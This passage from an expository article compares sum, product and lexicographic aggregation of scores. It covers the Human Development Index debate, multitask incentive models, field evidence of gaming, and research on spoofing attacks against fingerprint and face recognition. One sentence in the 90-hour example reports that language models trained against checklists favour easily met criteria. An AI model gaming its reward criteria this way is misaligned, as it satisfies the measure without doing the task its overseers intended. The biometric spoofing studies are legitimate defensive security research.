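| 20 | 70 |
| 40 | 75 |

The first two floors give scores 19 points apart, although both are tiny numbers meant to keep the formula from collapsing.

This problem is common in official statistics. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, examines several indices based on geometric means that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced in 2010. For its Gender Inequality Index, UNDP entered 0.1% for countries that had no women in parliament. Anand asks why it didn't enter 0.01% or 0.001%, since a small enough replacement can bring a geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero. Another of the indices adjusts for inequality between people, some of whom have no income or no schooling. Its designers found that different replacements for those zeros changed the ranking of countries.

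Anand also reports an oddity that the economist Amartya Sen pointed out to him in rules that replace only zeros. If a rule changes a 0 to a 1 and leaves every other score alone, a contractor with a quality score of 0.5 does worse than one with a score of 0, and would gain by reporting 0 instead. Raising every score below 1 to 1 prevents this.

A floor also helps options that deserve their low scores. With a floor of 20, a firm with 100 for safety, 100 for customer rating and a true 0 for quality has a product of 200,000 and ranks above C. Without the floor, its product is 0. A floor treats forged and honest zeros alike, so whether to use one depends on which kind is more likely on that signal. Anand would rather not use floors at all. He argues that if real data contain zeros and the index can't handle them, the analyst should replace the index rather than change the data.

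### The Human Development Index

The best-known argument about geometric aggregation concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which UNDP has published since 1990. The HDI combines life expectancy, schooling and the logarithm of national income per person, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 using fixed lower and upper bounds. It was the arithmetic mean of these three components until 2010, when UNDP switched to their geometric mean.

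UNDP changed the formula because the old one let a high score in one component fully compensate for a low score in another. Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, argues in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that a country hit by an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health after the crisis than before it, which an arithmetic mean can't express.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research group, objected to the trade-offs this created between income and length of life. He calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's HDI the same if life expectancy fell by a year. The answer was $0.51 for Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, $5.51 for Liberia and about $9,000 for the richest countries. By this measure, a policy that raised Zimbabwe's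 average income by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would have counted as progress. The switch lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries.

The value of a year in the richest country was more than 17,000 times that in the poorest, while average income was only 460 times higher. Under the old formula, the ratio would have been about 460, because income enters as a logarithm, which makes the value of a year proportional to income. The geometric mean accounts for the remaining factor of about 37.

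The product rule explains how 51 cents could be the right answer. Equal percentage changes in the components count equally. Zimbabwe's life expectancy was about 47 years and the lower bound was 20, so one more year added one part in 27 to the health component. Its income was $176 and the lower bound was $163, so its income component was only 0.012. A few cents were a noticeable percentage of that. In general, the value of a year is

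*Y* × ln(*Y* ÷ floor) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

where *Y* is income per person and the floor is the lower bound for income. For Zimbabwe this comes to about $0.50, close to Ravallion's figure. Moving the floor shows how much depends on it. The table recalculates the value of a year in Zimbabwe under both means, leaving the other bounds as UNDP set them in 2010.

| Lower bound for income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
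|---|---|---|
| $163 | $18 | $0.50 |
| $100 | $19 | $3.70 |
| $1 | $32 | $34 |

With the lower bound at $1, the two means give almost the same result for Zimbabwe. Ravallion found that changing the bounds alone would not have caused the large drop in his figures, which fits the table's first column. He added that other bounds would have made the switch of means matter less. A World Bank blog post says the lower bound for income is arguably too high.

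An index like this is also very sensitive to errors in its weakest component. If statisticians had put Zimbabwe's income at $189 instead of $176, its HDI would have risen from 0.14 to 0.17. The same gain would have required 25 more years of life expectancy. This matters even when the errors are honest, but a government that wanted a better HDI could get one most easily by overstating its weakest component.

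Zimbabwe had the lowest HDI, and the Democratic Republic of Congo had the next lowest, at 0.24. Anand quotes Ravallion's calculation that, with income and schooling unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up. Under the old formula, the same three components would have given Zimbabwe an HDI of a little over 0.3.

Rodríguez replied that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to lead lives they value, and doesn't put a price on a year of life. Once people can afford the essentials, extra income does little for their capabilities, so the huge valuations in rich countries mostly reflect how little another dollar does there. He also played down the effect on sub-Saharan Africa, whose HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

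Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that any composite index has built-in trade-offs. He argued that UNDP couldn't dismiss them as irrelevant after changing the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs. He also showed that the geometric mean substantially lowers the HDI of countries that already scored low, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Rodríguez's 1.8 percentage points and Ravallion's large revisions can both be correct, since a regional average can change little even when the HDI of a country with one component near zero falls sharply.

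Ravallion preferred an alternative index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which applies diminishing returns to each component separately and then adds the results. This is the same remedy as recoding the contractors' scores before adding them. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but finds that the HDI produces more sensible rankings.

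Anand wants UNDP to go back to the arithmetic mean. He argues that a year of life should count the same in every country, whatever its income or schooling. He also argues that the geometric mean fails UNDP's own justification for it, which was that changes in any component should not go unnoticed. If the components are 0.5, 0.4 and 0, raising the first to 0.8 leaves the geometric mean at 0, while the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

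In *On Human Development Indicators* (2018, revised 2019), a reply to Anand, Fleurbaey defends the geometric mean by separating two questions. The first is how much an extra year adds to a person's life. That depends on what the year is like, and most people would rather spend it with the income and education of Italy than with those of Zimbabwe. The second is whose life should have priority. That is for whoever weighs countries against each other to decide, and they can give more weight to the worse off. On this view, the HDI answers only the first question, and UNDP causes confusion by publishing a list of countries without answering the second. This is a good reply to the complaint about equal lives, but it doesn't explain why the year should be worth 50 cents.

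Fleurbaey partly agrees with Anand about the zeros. He thinks a product is acceptable if zero on each component marks a situation so catastrophic that the other components no longer matter. By that standard, the zero for schooling can't be set at no years of school, because people who can't read may still have rich lives. He suggests adding a constant to the years of schooling to account for what people learn at home. Where there is no strong argument for a particular zero, he wants analysts to check whether their conclusions hold with a different one.

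He also thinks critics exaggerate the sensitivity. With the other two components at 0.5, an extra hundredth on the third adds less than three hundredths to the HDI unless that component is below 0.02. However, Zimbabwe's income component was 0.012, so his reassurance doesn't apply there.

UNDP's lower bound for income doesn't meet Fleurbaey's standard. The bound, $163, was Zimbabwe's income in 2008, the lowest in the data. Zimbabwe would therefore have scored zero that year regardless of anything else about life there, including how long people lived.

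## Where a scored party puts its effort under each rule

Every cheat so far has changed a number without changing the work. A contractor that stays within the rules can instead choose where to spend its limited hours. Because it knows how the housing association will combine the signals, it can work on the ones that improve its overall result most.

### The multitask model

Economists first worked this problem out for employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but sees only imperfect measures of the results. The worker chooses an effort *t*ᵢ for each task, at a personal cost *C*, and earns a fixed amount plus a rate *α*ᵢ for every unit of measured performance on task *i*. The pay is therefore a weighted sum of signals, with the rates as weights. A worker who puts some effort into every task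 must be at a point where

*α*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ

for each of them. Here *C*ᵢ is the marginal cost of task *i*, meaning what a little more effort on it costs the worker. If a rate were above the marginal cost, the worker would do more of that task.

Suppose the worker's tiredness depends only on total time worked. An extra hour is then equally tiring on every task, so the worker does only the task that pays the highest rate, or splits time among several if they tie for the highest.

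Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a homeowner hiring a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous or attends to detail, and the job is worth nothing if the contractor neglects courtesy and detail altogether. The best linear contract is then a flat fee, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the contractor's attention to the schedule. This result assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

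The employer can also restrict the competing activities, or split the job so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. A housing association could similarly award fencing contracts on price and speed and pay a flat fee for repairs inside tenants' kitchens.

### Ninety hours to spend

In this example, a new firm has 90 hours to spend on raising three scores that all start at zero. A point of safety or work quality takes 3 hours to earn, and a point of customer rating takes 1. The sum and the product weight the three signals equally, and the lexicographic rule ranks safety first, then work quality, then customer rating.

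The firm spends *h*ᵢ hours on signal *i*, and each point on that signal takes *c*ᵢ hours, so *x*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ ÷ *c*ᵢ.

Under the sum, an hour on signal *i* adds *w*ᵢ ÷ *c*ᵢ to the total, however high the signal already is. The firm therefore spends all its hours on the signal with the highest *w*ᵢ ÷ *c*ᵢ until that signal reaches the top of its scale. Here an hour adds a third of a point to safety or quality and a whole point to rating, so all 90 hours go to rating. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021) proves the same result for a model with several rounds of scoring. Training language models against checklists also tends to favour criteria that are easy to meet.

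Under the product, taking logarithms gives

ln *G* = (*w*₁ ln *h*₁ + *w*₂ ln *h*₂ + …) − (*w*₁ ln *c*₁ + *w*₂ ln *c*₂ + …)

The second bracket doesn't depend on how the firm spends its time, so the number of hours each point takes has no effect on the best split. A further hour on signal *i* adds about *w*ᵢ ÷ *h*ᵢ to the logarithm. The firm does best when this ratio is the same for every signal, so each signal's share of the budget equals its share of the weight. With equal weights, each signal gets 30 hours, and the signals that take more hours per point end up with fewer points.

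Under the lexicographic rule, the firm spends all 90 of its hours on safety. If the association caps safety at 20 points, the firm reaches the cap after 60 hours and spends the other 30 on quality.

| Rule | Hours on safety, quality, rating | Resulting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0, 0, 90 | 0, 0, 90 |
| Product | 30, 30, 30 | 10, 10, 30 |
| Lexicographic | 90, 0, 0 | 30, 0, 0 |
| Lexicographic, safety capped at 20 | 60, 30, 0 | 20, 10, 0 |

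A firm that only has to beat one known rival can stop sooner, but under the sum and the product it still divides its hours in the same proportions. None of the rules gives the firm a reason to spend time on something the association cares about but doesn't score, such as courtesy to tenants.

### When the cheap signal is empty

Suppose customer rating is an empty signal that firms raise by pestering tenants for stars, which does the tenants no good. The firm then wastes all 90 hours under the sum, 30 under the product, and none under the lexicographic rule, as long as rating comes last.

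If rating came first, the firm would waste all 90 hours under the lexicographic rule, as it does under the sum. With rating first but capped at 20, the firm spends 20 hours on stars and the other 70 on the next criterion, so it wastes less than under the product. But a cap can also hurt, because if rating comes second and safety is capped at 20, the firm wastes the 30 hours it has left over.

The lexicographic firm wastes no hours but does no work on quality, while the firm under the product reaches 10 on both of the real criteria. An association that adds up real points would prefer the lexicographic result (30 against 20), but one in the position of Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner, for whom neglecting quality makes the job worthless, would prefer the product's.

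The association may suspect that rating is empty and cut its weight. The effect depends on the rule.

| Weight on rating (others at 1) | Hours wasted, sum | Hours wasted, product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 18 |
| 0.34 | 90 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4 |

A point of rating takes a third as much effort as a point of anything else, so under the sum the firm doesn't shift its effort until the weight on rating falls below a third. It then stops working on rating completely. Under the product, the firm shifts its effort gradually as the weight changes, which makes the product safer for a buyer who doesn't know how much effort each point takes. The sum is better for a buyer who does know, because a small enough weight removes all of the wasted effort.

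If the rating scale has a maximum, an empty signal does less harm when it is very easy to raise than when it is moderately easy. If each point took six minutes, the firm would reach 100 in ten hours and, under either scalarisation, spend the other 80 hours on real work. If each point took 54 minutes, then under the sum the firm would spend its whole 90-hour budget reaching 100.

### Firms that already have scores

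The shares under the product assume that the firm starts from zero. A firm with existing scores *s*ᵢ chooses its hours *h*ᵢ to maximise the sum of the terms *w*ᵢ ln(*c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ), where *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ is the number of hours it would take to earn the existing score. With equal weights, the firm raises the signal with the lowest total hours, *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ, to the level of the next lowest, then raises both together, and so on until its hours run out.

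| Starting scores (safety, quality, rating) | Worth in hours | Hours spent under the product | Hours wasted on rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 30, 30, 30 | 30 |
| 10, 10, 90 | 30, 30, 90 | 45, 45, 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 60 | 30, 30, 60 | 40, 40, 10 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 0 | 60, 60, 0 | 10, 10, 70 | 70 |
| 30, 30, 0 | 90, 90, 0 | 0, 0, 90 | 90 |

The firm in the last row has a decent record and no stars, and it wastes its entire budget, as it would under the sum. This happens when an association adds an empty criterion to an established scheme.

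The same problem affects A, B and C. Given how much an hour of work raises each score, the product makes an hour on rating more valuable than an hour on quality until the rating is three times the quality score. All three contractors have quality scores of at least 40, so the rating would have to reach at least 120 on a scale that ends at 100. Whether the association adds or multiplies, each contractor therefore pushes its rating to 100 before working on anything else, which wastes 40 hours for A, 30 for B and 50 for C. The product limits waste to a third only for newcomers, or for everybody if the association scores each period's work afresh.

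### Work that raises several signals at once

In the example, each hour raises one signal, but real work often raises several at once. A better site supervisor might prevent accidents, improve the workmanship and please the tenants.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model a student whose teacher sees a test score and a homework score. The student can cheat on the test, copy the homework, or study, which raises both scores. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of study adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If both count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies, although study is not the fastest way to raise either score.

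This stops working if an hour of study adds only 1 point to each score. The student can then replace it with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same scores, and use the remaining 20 minutes to raise them, so no rule that rewards higher scores can make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no mixture of other actions can match the scores from the desired effort in less time, some weighted sum makes that effort a best response. A weighted sum can therefore induce any allocation of effort that some other rule rewarding higher scores can induce.

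This is consistent with the 90-hour example, where the product drew 30 hours to each signal and the sum didn't, because the sum there used equal weights. With weights of 3, 3 and 1, an hour earns the same on every signal, so 30 hours on each becomes a best response under the sum, but so does spending all 90 hours on rating. Kleinberg and Raghavan's definition requires only that the intended allocation be among the best ones, and a buyer would want more than that. The buyer would also need to know the costs to find those weights, and one set of weights has to suit every bidder. Kleinberg and Raghavan analyze a single agent, or a group with identical costs, and leave mixed groups to later work.

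The theorem is more useful when the desired work raises several signals. Suppose an hour of site supervision adds 0.3 points to each of the three signals, and the party can still raise them one at a time as before.

- Under the equal-weight sum, supervision earns 0.9 points an hour and chasing stars earns 1, so the firm spends all 90 hours on stars.
- Raising the weights on safety and quality to 1.2 lifts supervision to 1.02 an hour, and the firm spends all 90 hours supervising.
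- Under the equal-weight product, it supervises for about 86 hours and chases stars for 4, with no adjustment to the weights.
- Under the lexicographic rule, it does neither. Work aimed purely at safety adds a third of a point an hour to the first signal, slightly more than supervision does.

The sum failed here because its weights were slightly wrong, whereas the lexicographic rule fails because it gives no credit for the improvements in quality and rating that come with supervision.

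Work with lasting effects has a similar advantage. In *Stateful Strategic Regression*, the value of an action includes its effect on scores in later rounds. If a point of safety training counts in four tenders, it earns four points for 3 hours of work, while a fake star that counts once earns one point for 1 hour, so under the sum the firm would train its staff. If fake stars stay on the website just as long, the advantage disappears.

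### Rising costs, noise and costs the buyer can't see

The example assumes that every point on a signal takes the same number of hours, which makes the sum look worse than it often is. Suppose the hours needed rise with the square of the score, so that the second 10 points take three times as many hours as the first 10, and any given score on rating still takes a third of the hours it would on each of the other signals. The party then puts 60% of its hours into rating under the sum, instead of all of them, and still exactly a third under the product. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to a broader family of cost functions, and to people who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the signals.

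Noise matters less to the firm's choice than to the buyer's. If errors in the three signals average out to zero and are independent of one another, they don't change the expected sum or the expected product with weights of 1, so a firm that maximises its expected score spends its hours as before. An employer who has to compensate a worker for risk should still respond to noise. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest case, where the tasks don't compete for effort, the best rate is

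*α*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ ÷ (1 + *r* *C*ᵢᵢ *σ*ᵢ²)

*B*ᵢ is the employer's gain from a little more effort on the task, *r* is the worker's aversion to risk, *C*ᵢᵢ is how fast the marginal cost rises, and *σ*ᵢ² is the variance of the measurement error. A noisier signal should get a lower weight.

The sum has the most trouble when the scorer doesn't know which tasks a party finds harder. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) consider a worker with two tasks, one harder than the other, where only the worker knows which. If both tasks pay the same rate, each type of worker does only the easier one. To get a worker who finds task 2 twice as hard to do both, the employer must pay twice as much for task 2. But a worker who finds task 2 easier would sign that contract and do only task 2. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts gets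 both types to work on both tasks.

One proposal is to keep the weights uncertain. The employer announces two weightings, each favouring a different task, and commits to picking one at random. A worker who dislikes risk then does some of both tasks as insurance. The employer has to compensate the worker for the extra risk, so the scheme isn't always worthwhile, and it does nothing if the worker is only mildly averse to risk. Kleinberg and Raghavan are generally sceptical of secrecy because decisions reveal information about the rule, and insiders get it first. Random weights avoid part of that objection because nobody knows which weighting will apply until the draw.

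A product achieves the same result without a lottery, at least for firms starting from zero. Both types divide their hours according to the weights, whichever task they find easier. MacDonald and Marx (2001) reach a related conclusion about pay in *Adverse Specialization*. When an employer needs several tasks done and a worker would rather concentrate on one, the best scheme gives large rewards only for success on several tasks at once.

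### Evidence from real schemes

*U.S. News* has for years ranked law schools in the United States by a published weighted sum. Its 2013 method, as cited by Ederer and colleagues, gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to job placement and 15% to resources. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median entrance score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure. These cases don't show how much of their effort schools put into such tactics.

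A field experiment in Chinese factories comes closer to measuring the diversion. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) paid workers a bonus for quantity and secretly hired inspectors to check quality. The factories' own inspections were light and, according to an earlier version of the paper, didn't identify who had made a faulty item, so workers risked little by rushing. Quality fell as quantity rose, but the effect was statistically significant only among workers on a flat base salary. Workers on piece rates may already have been rushing before the bonus.

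Hospitals respond too, though less sharply than the model's all-or-nothing firm. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, adjusts up to 3% of a hospital's future payments according to a composite score. *Economic Incentives in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (Norton, 2024) tested whether hospitals improved more on measures where improvement would raise the composite more, and found that they did on 7 of 15 measures. For about a third of hospitals, one more or one fewer death would have made no difference to future payments because of how the formula converts results into points. *Moneyball in Medicare* (Norton, Lawton and Li) examined about 2,700 hospitals from 2015 to 2018 and found that the response isn't proportional to the incentive. Norton describes a large jump in response as soon as the incentive becomes positive, so even a small reward can be enough to prompt one.

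The same composite lets a hospital earn the same points by reducing deaths or by reducing spending, which creates an exchange rate between the two that nobody seems to have intended. Norton calculates that the formula values a year of healthy life at about $1.2 million of savings, while the usual range for medical treatments is $50,000 to $200,000.

Few studies compare adding and multiplying directly. *A Structural Model of a Multitasking Salesforce* studies loan officers at a microfinance bank, whose pay depends on both finding new loans and collecting old ones. It fits a model to the bank's data and simulates other pay schemes, which gives weaker evidence than an experiment would. It finds two kinds of officer, "hunters", who are better at finding loans, and "farmers", who are better at collecting them. Multiplying the two measures makes hunters specialise less than adding them does, as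 the effort model would suggest, but it makes farmers perform worse. Splitting the job, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, also hurts the bank in these simulations, because officers who are good at finding loans know things about customers that the bank doesn't, and the harm from the loans they choose outweighs the gain in efficiency.

The farmers' result fits the 90-hour example without gaming. If customer rating were a genuine signal and a point were worth the same on every criterion, the firm would deliver 90 points of real value under the sum and only 50 under the product, because the product makes it spend 60 hours on the work it does least efficiently.

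## Tests with one forged signal in fingerprint and face recognition

Contractors who win jobs by faking one score rarely admit it, so it's hard to find out how often the trick works under each rule. Biometric recognition comes close to a controlled test, because researchers know who the impostors are and can count how many get in. A system that checks visitors by fingerprint and face compares each trait with a stored sample and gives it a *match score*, which is higher when the two look more alike. An aggregation rule, which this field calls a fusion rule, combines the two scores, and the system accepts the visitor if the result reaches a threshold. An impostor who uses a fake fingerprint and their own face has gamed only one of the two signals.

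Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, define the error rates that these tests use:

- The *false rejection rate* is the share of genuine users the system turns away.
- The *false acceptance rate* is the share of impostors it lets in when they forge nothing and present their own fingerprint and face.
- The *spoof false acceptance rate*, or false acceptance under forgery, is the share of impostors it lets in when they forge at least one trait.

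Forgery doesn't affect genuine users' scores, so it leaves the false rejection rate unchanged. But any rule looks secure if its threshold is high enough to reject many genuine users. A comparison is fair only if the rules reject equal shares of genuine users, and not every study ensures this.

### How the threshold changes the flip point

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, and the system must admit a genuine visitor who scores 0.9 on fingerprint but, in bad light, only 0.2 on face. The threshold can then be at most 1.1 for the sum of the two scores, 0.18 for their product and 0.2 for their minimum. The table gives the score a forged fingerprint needs to pass at each threshold.

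| Impostor's own face score | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 (impossible) | Impossible |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the scores stops impostors whose faces match worse than the genuine visitor's did in bad light, but it makes forgery easier for impostors whose faces match better. Taking the minimum has both effects more strongly. The safest rule therefore depends on how often impostors get a passable score on the trait they didn't forge.

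The fourth common rule, the *likelihood ratio*, calculates how many times more common each score is among genuine users than among impostors. If the two scores are independent within each group, the rule multiplies the two ratios. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues note in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* that this rule is optimal when the score distributions are known exactly, meaning it has the lowest false rejection rate for any given false acceptance rate.

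That guarantee covers only the impostors the designer anticipated. A forger's fingerprint score is very different from an ordinary impostor's, and the ratio for a single trait has no upper limit. If a visitor's fingerprint score is 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, and their face score is 100 times as common among impostors as among genuine users, the combined ratio still favours the visitor by 100 to 1.

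### Perfect forgeries

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, tested designers' earlier assumption that an impostor would have to forge both traits to fool a two-trait system. They simulated a perfect forgery by drawing the forged trait's score from the scores of genuine users. According to Akhtar and colleagues' summary of the results, a perfect fake fingerprint alone could dramatically raise false acceptance under both a weighted sum and the likelihood ratio.

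Rodrigues and his co-authors proposed two more robust rules. One uses fuzzy logic, and the other, the extended likelihood ratio, counts forgers among the impostors. Suppose a fraction *ε* of all impostors present a perfect fake fingerprint with their own face. Any fingerprint score is then at least *ε* times as common among impostors as among genuine users, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ *ε*. The extended rule caps each signal's ratio in this way. With the settings from the 2009 paper, about 0.13% of impostors successfully forge only the fingerprint, which caps its ratio at about 770. A visitor whose face score is 1,000 times as common among impostors as among genuine users can't reach a combined ratio of 1, however good the fake.

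The cap depends on a guess about how often people forge and how often they succeed. In later slides, *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledge that each trait's security had so far been rated subjectively, such as low, medium or high.

Two studies from 2011 relaxed the assumption of perfect forgery but still simulated the fakes. Hariri and Shokouhi (2011), in *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems*, varied the forged scores from ordinary to completely convincing and combined them by sum, by product and by a Bayesian rule. The combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than a single matcher (the program that produces the match score). The exceptions may occur because a second trait gives an impostor another thing to forge. Akhtar and colleagues used real match scores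 from 517 people and varied a "fake strength" from 0 (no better than the impostor's own trait) to 1 (a perfect copy). They found that the likelihood ratio could be highly vulnerable even to weak forgeries of one trait.

### Real forgeries

Researchers at the University of Cagliari then tested actual forgeries. The fullest account is Akhtar's *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (2012), which uses four sets of forged fingerprints and three of forged faces. No public collection had forgeries of both traits from the same people, so Akhtar paired one person's face with another person's fingerprint. He fitted the rules on 40% of these composite people, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

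The table shows his results for the most convincing fingerprint forgeries, paired with convincing face forgeries. He set each threshold so that 1% of ordinary impostors were accepted. The fitted weighted sum uses the weights that best separated genuine users from impostors in the training data.

| Rule | Genuine users rejected | Forged face accepted | Forged fingerprint accepted | Both forged, accepted | Forged fingerprint accepted, if perfect |
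|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 17.4% | 15.6% | 28.4% | 46.0% | 69.0% |
| Fitted weighted sum | 5.1% | 2.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% | 95.1% |
| Product | 5.2% | 1.9% | 63.2% | 66.6% | 94.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.5% | 1.2% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 95.2% |

An impostor who forged only the fingerprint got past the better-performing rules nearly two-thirds of the time. Forging the face as well raised the success rate by only about three percentage points under the product rule, because the fingerprint matcher was much more accurate than the face matcher and largely determined the result.

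The equal-weight sum looks far safer against fake fingerprints, but it also rejected more than three times as many genuine users. It gave the poor face matcher as much influence as the good fingerprint matcher. The product and the fitted weighted sum have nearly the same results in every column, so most of the product's gain over the equal-weight sum in this test could also have come from better weights.

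The assumption of perfect forgery overstated the danger from fake fingerprints. It predicted 94% acceptance under the product rule, but the actual rate was 63%. With a less convincing set of fakes, the predicted rate was 96% and the actual rate was 20%. For the convincing face forgeries, the prediction of 2.3% was close to the actual 1.9%. The group's journal article, *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues, 2012), also concludes that the assumption can be too pessimistic, though it confirms that forging one trait is enough to fool a combined system.

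Akhtar writes that the extended likelihood ratio did significantly worse than the standard rules. At this threshold, his figures for it are within half a point of those for the ordinary likelihood ratio on every measure, so they don't support that claim or show any benefit from the extension.

### Forgeries of every quality

Real fakes vary, and a designer can't collect every kind in advance. In their 2016 work, Biggio and colleagues modelled the range between useless and perfect by setting

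forged score = *α* × (a genuine user's score) + (1 − *α*) × (an ordinary impostor's score)

where *α* is a random number between 0 and 1. They fitted its distribution to the known fakes. The average *α* for the different groups of forgeries ran from 0.08 to 0.40 for fingerprints and from 0.38 to 0.91 for faces. The same forgery technique gave similar values across different sensors, matchers and groups of people, so a designer can use the fitted values to simulate an attack on a system nobody has attacked yet.

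They then compared ten rules on newer forgeries that had not been used to build the model, again with composite people and 25 runs. They set each rule's threshold to reject 2% of genuine users, which makes this a fairer comparison than Akhtar's. The table shows six of the rules. The last column assumes that half of all impostors forge nothing, a quarter forge the fingerprint and a quarter forge the face.

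| Rule | Ordinary impostors accepted | Forged fingerprint accepted | Forged face accepted | All impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% | 9.6% |
| Fitted weighted sum | 0.0% | 25.8% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Minimum | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% | 17.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% | 10.2% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% | 13.7% |

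The product let in the fewest impostors overall of the ten rules. Its whole advantage over the sum comes from forged faces. An impostor with a forged face still reliably scores close to zero on the fingerprint, and multiplying by that score keeps the combined score low. The product does no better than the sum against forged fingerprints, because strangers often score nearly as well as the account holder on the face. These results, from real people, follow the same pattern as the flip-point table.

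The 2.5-point gap in overall acceptance between the product and the sum is uncertain. It is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 4.8 points for the product and 6.1 for the sum, and all the runs drew on the same 50 faces. When Biggio and colleagues simulated the strongest known forgeries instead, the product let in 17.1% of impostors and the sum 17.8%. A classifier they had trained on such simulations did best there, at 14.0%, but it did worse than the product on the newer fakes, at 9.3%. They warn that an untrained rule like the product may do well only when the scores happen to have a suitable distribution.

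The product's error rates also depend on which score is treated as zero, here the lowest score in the training data. A person using the system cannot change this zero point, but the published error rates cover only that one choice.

The minimum did worst of the ten rules, although in theory it resists a single forged signal best. As Biggio and colleagues explain, it accepts a visitor only if both scores clear a threshold. Because genuine users sometimes score badly on one trait, the designer has to lower the threshold for both traits to reject only 2% of them. The lower face threshold then lets through a stranger who brings a fake fingerprint.

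The extended likelihood ratio has a similar problem. In this test it was set up on the assumption that a quarter of impostors present a perfect fake fingerprint, which caps the fingerprint's ratio at 4. The capped rule accepted half of the forged fingerprints, more than the uncapped rule did. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the assumption of perfect forgery. The cap probably also discarded so much evidence from real fingerprints that the threshold had to be lowered to keep accepting genuine users.

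### Five signals instead of two

In *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (2016), Wild, Radu and colleagues gave each of 85 composite people four fingerprints and a face, then replaced one to five of these samples, chosen at random, with forgeries. They report the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts impostors.

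Under the sum, the equal error rate was 0% with no forgeries, 2.32% with one and 12.24% with five. The product was worse, at 3.35% with one forgery and 15.72% with five. This is the opposite of the 2016 Cagliari result, and it's surprising because an impostor with one fake still has four low, unforged scores to pull the product down. One possible reason is that a genuine user now has five chances of a score near zero, and any one such score can block the match.

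The median, the middle of the five scores, did better than either. Its error was 0.42% with no forgeries, 0.87% with one and 1.20% with two. If an impostor forges two of the five scores, the middle score is still genuine, so the forgeries help very little. The method loses a little accuracy when nobody cheats, and it needs at least three signals.

In the Cagliari tests, forging the fingerprint helped an attacker more than forging the face. Wild and colleagues found the opposite. In their test, a single forged face raised the sum rule's error to 7.33%, while a forged fingerprint raised it to only 1.19%. They attribute this partly to the poor quality of their face images. Designers would have to test their own matchers to know which signal to guard.

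The study also tested a gate, which rejects any visitor whose sample looks fake. Many systems do this with a *liveness detector*, software that estimates whether a sample comes from a living person. Rejecting anyone with at least one suspicious sample out of five gave an error of about 22%, because the detector's mistakes add up. For example, five independent checks that each wrongly failed 5% of live samples would together turn away 23% of honest visitors. Wild and colleagues instead used the same detector's estimates as extra signals. They discarded samples far from the median on match score and liveness together, then averaged the rest, which kept the error between 0.47% and 1.81% however many samples the impostor had forged.

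### One check after another

The rules so far combine all the scores at once, an approach called parallel fusion. In *serial fusion*, the system checks one trait first and checks the next only if needed. A typical system might accept a visitor who scores above 0.8 on the first trait, reject one who scores below 0.3, and check the second trait for everyone in between.

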